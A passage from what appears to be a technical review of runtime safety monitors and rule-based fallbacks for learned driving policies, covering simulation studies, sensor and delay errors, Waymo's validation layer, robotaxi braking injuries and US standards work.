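Collision-focused switching did not improve mission success, unsurprisingly, because the monitors did not track checkpoints. This is evidence against treating collision avoidance as the whole task, but not against Simplex, because the switch could also depend on route conditions. The third row for monitors that look ahead only for collisions, and the row for current route rules, also show that neither looking ahead nor checking route rules was enough alone. The stated margins of about 0.09 may be too narrow, because the 108 drives used only three random seeds.

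When the monitor predicted four steps ahead instead of one, success rose from 0.52 to 0.72 and fallback activations fell from 16.8 to 5.2 per drive. Longer predictions brought almost no further gain. In drives without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This erratic pattern probably comes from a tiny sample. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six drives per setting.

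Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failed drives with the full monitor. The fallback, which mostly keeps to its lane and slows down, took over in all 30, but the mission still failed. The car also broke a safety limit in 24 of the drives, and 21 of the drives took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the weak point is the fallback's ability to recover, not fault detection. But the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in nine of the drives, so detection was also part of the problem.

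A separate pilot study replaced the rule-based planner with a pre-trained DQN and ran 36 drives per method. The DQN completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with collision-focused Simplex and 75% with the full monitor. The 28% is weak evidence about DRL in general, because Tsai and Hariri used a policy trained for ordinary motorway driving without retraining it for checkpoints. The rule-based planner also completed 75% of missions with the full monitor in this pilot. Because the two planners are very different, their equal scores suggest that much of the success in completing the route came from the monitor and its fallback.

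## Monitors in real vehicles

Most of the monitors described so far received the exact position and speed of every nearby car from a simulator or a processed recording. A real car has to estimate these values from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor's safety proof applies to the estimated traffic, which may differ from the real traffic. A sensor error can also cause the policy to make a mistake, and a monitor that receives the same error can't correct it.

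### Where the assumptions can fail

The most serious sensor error is missing a car altogether. The monitor then approves the lane change, because the distance rule has no gap to check and set-based prediction has no car whose movements it can predict. Repeated measurements help only if the misses are independent. If the sensors miss a car at random in one measurement out of 100, they miss it three times in a row about once in a million, but if the car is hidden behind a lorry, they miss it all three times.

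Even perfect sensors have a limited range. Under the basic safe-distance formula, with braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, a controlled car at 25 m/s needs a gap of 101 m to a car approaching from behind at 40 m/s (144 km/h). If the rear sensors reach only 80 m, the monitor can approve the lane change while the fast car is just out of range. To rule this out, the monitor has to assume that such a car is always just beyond the sensors' reach. The controlled car would then have to speed up to 31 m/s before every lane change. In their policy's input, Yan and colleagues instead assume that the imaginary car behind stands still.

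A wet road weakens braking. If two cars drive at the same speed and lose the same amount of grip, their stopping distances grow equally, so the weaker braking matters little. It matters much more when their speeds differ. In the earlier example of a stationary lorry, the fallback controller began to brake at 30 m/s from 60 m away and stopped with 4 m to spare. If a wet road halved the car's braking to 4 m/s², it would hit the lorry at 20.5 m/s (74 km/h).

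Other drivers may also exceed the assumed limits, and they may do so more often around automated cars. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment on a US proposal for optional lamps that would identify such cars. The commenter, Maxim Vovenko, warns that drivers who expect an automated car to avoid every collision may cut in front of it or brake suddenly to provoke it. He has no data for this prediction, but limits based on recordings of people driving among people don't account for how they might drive around automated cars.

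### What a delay or a speed error costs

Suppose the controlled car drives at 25 m/s and is about to move into a gap in the next lane. The car ahead of the gap also drives at 25 m/s, and the car behind the gap drives at 30 m/s. With the same braking and reaction time as above, the lane change needs 25.0 m ahead and 47.2 m behind.

If the monitor's data is 0.3 s old, the car ahead may have started braking just after the measurement. The delay therefore adds to the controlled car's reaction time, and the gap ahead must be 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 m longer. The car behind has come 1.5 m closer even at a steady speed. If it has also been accelerating at 3 m/s², it is now driving at 30.9 m/s, and the measured gap behind must be at least 53.1 m.

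A speed error of 2 m/s increases the total gap required even more. The car behind needs a gap of 56.9 m if it is actually driving at 32 m/s, and the controlled car needs 31.0 m if the car ahead is actually driving at 23 m/s.

| Error to allow for | Gap ahead | Gap behind | Both gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 m | 47.2 m | 72.2 m |
| Data 0.3 s old | 32.5 m | 53.1 m | 85.6 m |
| Speeds wrong by 2 m/s | 31.0 m | 56.9 m | 87.9 m |
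| Both errors | 38.5 m | 63.7 m | 102.2 m |

Together, the two errors increase the space needed by 30 m, or about 40%. Speed errors are expensive because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The extra gap for each additional metre per second of the following car's speed $v_f$ is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial v_f} = \frac{v_f}{a} + t = \frac{30}{8} + 1 = 4.75 \text{ m}$$

An error of one metre in the car's position, by contrast, changes the required gap by only one metre.

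### Allowing for errors in the data

The simplest remedy is to add margins like those in the table. Set-based prediction can include them from the start. If a car's measured position may be wrong by $e$ and its speed by $\delta$, the stretch of road it could occupy after $t$ seconds is

$$at^2 + 2e + 2\delta t$$

long, plus the length of the car. With a limit of 8 m/s² and errors of 1 m and 2 m/s, the stretch after 1.6 seconds grows from 20 m to 29 m. The guarantee then holds for any error within these bounds, but the monitor rejects more usable gaps, which are already scarce in dense traffic. And no margin around detected cars protects against one that the sensors have missed.

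A fixed margin for delay can be larger than necessary because it ignores what the controlled car has done since the last measurement. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, extends shields to delayed observations. From the last observed situation and the commands already sent to the car, the shield computes every situation that could have developed since. It permits an action only if the action is safe in all of them. For example, if the car has been braking at 8 m/s² throughout a 0.3 s delay, the shield can use a speed 2.4 m/s below the last measurement.

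The number of possible situations grows quickly with the delay. In the grid example of Jin and colleagues, data two steps old would leave 25 possible positions for an obstacle after the next step, instead of five. The shield must therefore intervene earlier, while at least one action is still safe in every possible situation. It also needs an upper limit on the delay, because its safety guarantee fails if the data is older than that. Cano Córdoba tested the method on a grid and in the CARLA simulator, but not in a real car, where sensor delays vary.

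Conformance tests check whether the assumed limits hold in recorded traffic. Engineers compute the region each recorded car should stay in and count the cars that leave it. If none of the 110,000 vehicles in the highD recordings left its region, the rule of three would put the share of drivers who do so below about one in 37,000 at 95% confidence. The bound for lane changes is weaker, about one in 1,900, because the recordings include only 5,600 complete lane changes.

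These bounds apply only to traffic like that on the recorded German motorways. A car in service could continue the test by logging every vehicle that leaves the region predicted for it. Engineers can test the controlled car in the same way, by measuring its braking on wet roads and the age of its sensor data.

### A rule-based fallback in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, tested a learned planner with a rule-based fallback on public roads. The planner is a neural network that uses the car's perception data, a detailed map and the route to propose a path for the next few seconds.

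The planner learned by imitation, not reinforcement, from 300 hours of human driving. Training reduced the distance between the planner's path and the human driver's, with no reward for speed or progress. A policy trained by reinforcement might propose different unsafe manoeuvres, or propose them more often, so the results don't apply directly to the lane-change policies in the earlier chapters.

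The fallback layer checks each proposed path in three ways:

- The car must be able to drive it, within limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
- It must obey traffic rules such as red lights, stop signs and right of way.
- It must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them in distance or time.

If the path fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some keep the car's speed, some keep a distance to the car ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same checks on these and chooses the one closest to the planner's original path.

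Vitelli and colleagues first compared the planner with and without this layer in simulation, using 80 hours of recorded city driving. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could brake to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
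| Driving much slower than the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. Close calls probably fell less than collisions because some prevented collisions became close calls. Collisions and close calls together fell by 70%.

The layer kept collisions low even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which made far more mistakes on their own. But 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is one every 217 miles (350 km), which is too many to support the conclusion by Vitelli and colleagues that engineers can safely deploy even an immature planner behind the layer. They also describe a remaining failure in which the planner drove close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about how close to the line the vehicle could drive, and its predictions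 did not fully allow for uncertainty about what the other vehicle would do.

The simulation also does not account for sensor errors, because its scenes consist of what the car's perception system recorded. If the sensors missed a road user, that person is missing from the simulation too, and driving into them would not count as a collision.

The system drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. It merged, gave way to pedestrians and passed parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test shows that the design can work with real sensors, but 150 miles is too short to measure its safety. At the simulated collision rate, a drive of that length would have about a 50% chance of avoiding a collision. The paper does not report how many times a safety driver took over.

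### A monitor that never switched

A monitor can change how a car drives without detecting a danger. *Causal Scene Narration*, a 2026 study of a driving model that plans from camera images and text, added a Simplex switch. It handed control to the fallback controller if the planned path did not point at least 20° towards the commanded side before a turn, or if the car stayed still for about 1.5 seconds with the throttle applied.

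The team logged both conditions in 96 drives in CARLA, and neither occurred. The car's behaviour still changed because the software around the switch limited every steering command to 80% of the maximum and every throttle command to 90%, regardless of danger.

The researchers measured the monitor's effect with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. For one version of the model, adding the monitor raised the average score slightly, from 32.5 to 33.2. When the same model received more detailed descriptions of the traffic, the monitor lowered the score from 40.5 to 35.7. According to the researchers, the model steered harder to avoid hazards with the extra detail, and the steering limit cut these manoeuvres short.

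This explanation is plausible, since the Simplex switch can't have caused the drop, but the team did not repeat the drives without the limits. The study also calls the drop systematic, although the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. The finding that the switch never activated is more reliable. Without the log, readers might have credited the small gain to the switch.

Studies should report how often a monitor intervened, why and for how long, and should list any permanent limits separately. Vitelli and colleagues come close by reporting the share of driving time in which the monitor intervened and a breakdown of causes in simulation. It would also help to know how many interventions were necessary. In a simulator, researchers can find out by rerunning each rejected action without the monitor and counting how many lead to a crash.

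### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for the software's actions. Large models learn to drive first, and smaller versions that can run in a car learn from them. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then checks the paths that the learned model generates.

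Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), written by its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai, adds that this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it differs from the verified switch of a Simplex design. Proving that it catches every dangerous path would involve the same difficulties as proving that the policy is safe.

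It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the 2025 post, Waymo's central AI model produces both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the onboard layer relies on those signals, or on the same list of detected objects, both the policy and the check could miss a car that isn't on that list.

Neither description of the layer includes how often it rejects a path, how many rejections are mistaken, what the car does instead, or what limits it assumes on other drivers' behavior. The posts also don't separate lane changes from other driving. Without this information, nobody outside the company can compare the layer with the monitors in published research.

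The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. This is strong evidence for the cars as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, published the same month, reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The layer's role in those incidents is also unknown.

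Thirumalai argues that a separate check is essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he warns that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on a single "end-to-end" system, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands. He objects that such systems are hard to inspect. This is reasonable, but because he is describing rivals, their own statements would be better evidence of what onboard checks they use.

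### Needless braking

Sensors can also report an obstacle that isn't there, and a monitor that brakes for it endangers the people in the car and the driver behind.

Suppose the controlled car and the car behind it are both driving at 25 m/s, 15 m apart, and the monitor brakes at 8 m/s² because it mistakes a shadow on the road for an obstacle. If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes just as hard, the cars still collide with a speed difference of 8 m/s (29 km/h). If the monitor had braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind could have avoided the crash by braking at about 3.3 m/s².

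In the CARLA study, the team also tested a simpler monitor that made an emergency stop whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. It often braked unnecessarily, and the car stopped and restarted until the drive timed out. The average driving score fell by about a third, from 32.5 to 22.0. The extra braking did not make the driving safer, since the penalties for collisions and broken rules also increased.

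In Vitelli and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the fallback layer reduced uncomfortable braking by 92%. The planner alone often braked abruptly, and the layer rejected paths with too much jerk. The layer could also choose a gentler alternative, while the monitor in CARLA had only one response. The studies used different planners and simulators, but the comparison suggests that a fallback with several levels of braking causes fewer problems.

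Reports from test fleets show that sudden braking injures people. TechCrunch examined injury records from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA for test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes 16 to Waymo's contractor and up to eight to Zoox, and reports that no collisions were involved. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days.

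Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* dates TechCrunch's report to September 2026, but the Chinese article cited the report's figures on 31 August. Engadget says that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury, and that the cars often braked for debris that did not exist. Zoox contractors also described software shutdowns that stopped the car abruptly.

None of these accounts identifies a runtime monitor as the cause. A false detection can make the driving software brake even without a monitor, and a shutdown can stop the car without any decision about traffic. A monitor using the same sensors might also have braked, but the published details don't show whether one did. The figures also omit the distance driven, so they don't give an injury rate.

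Zoox's earlier record shows that such problems can persist. According to 凤凰网, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Zoox test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to fix their braking, and NHTSA later closed the case after confirming that a software update had solved the problem. But according to SlashGear, Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

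Requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before braking reduces false alarms but makes the monitor more likely to miss a real one. In lane changing, a monitor can partly avoid this trade-off by blocking a lane change on weak evidence but requiring stronger evidence before it brakes hard. Blocking a lane change before it begins usually just makes the car wait, while emergency braking in fast traffic can cause a crash. This approach helps less once the car is halfway across, when stopping the manoeuvre is also risky.

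### US performance standards

As of autumn 2026, the United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes existing vehicle safety standards as "primarily designed around human-driven vehicles". In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an industry standards body, to gather data and speed up work on the first standards for automated driving. In early November, an opinion article in Streetsblog USA described these standards as still under development.

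NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Stillman that the agency would first ask the public and industry which driving skills an automated car must have and how to test them. He wants objective requirements so that manufacturers can know for certain whether a vehicle passes, and he aims to finish before the end of President Trump's term.

Tests of the whole car could reveal late braking or an unsafe lane change, but they might not check a monitor's assumptions. A car might pass every test on a dry track and still have a monitor that overestimates how well it brakes in the rain. A distance requirement like the UN lane-change criterion is easier to check but covers only one part of the manoeuvre. The Streetsblog article proposes that manufacturers also show what the car does when its confidence drops, which would test the fallback too.

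NHTSA is adapting existing rules to cars without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* describes a June 2026 proposal that keeps the required stopping distances but measures them from the moment the driving system sends its electronic braking command. The brake test would therefore exclude any earlier delay in the sensors or the monitor, although a delay of 0.3 s at 30 m/s adds 9 m to the distance the car needs to stop.
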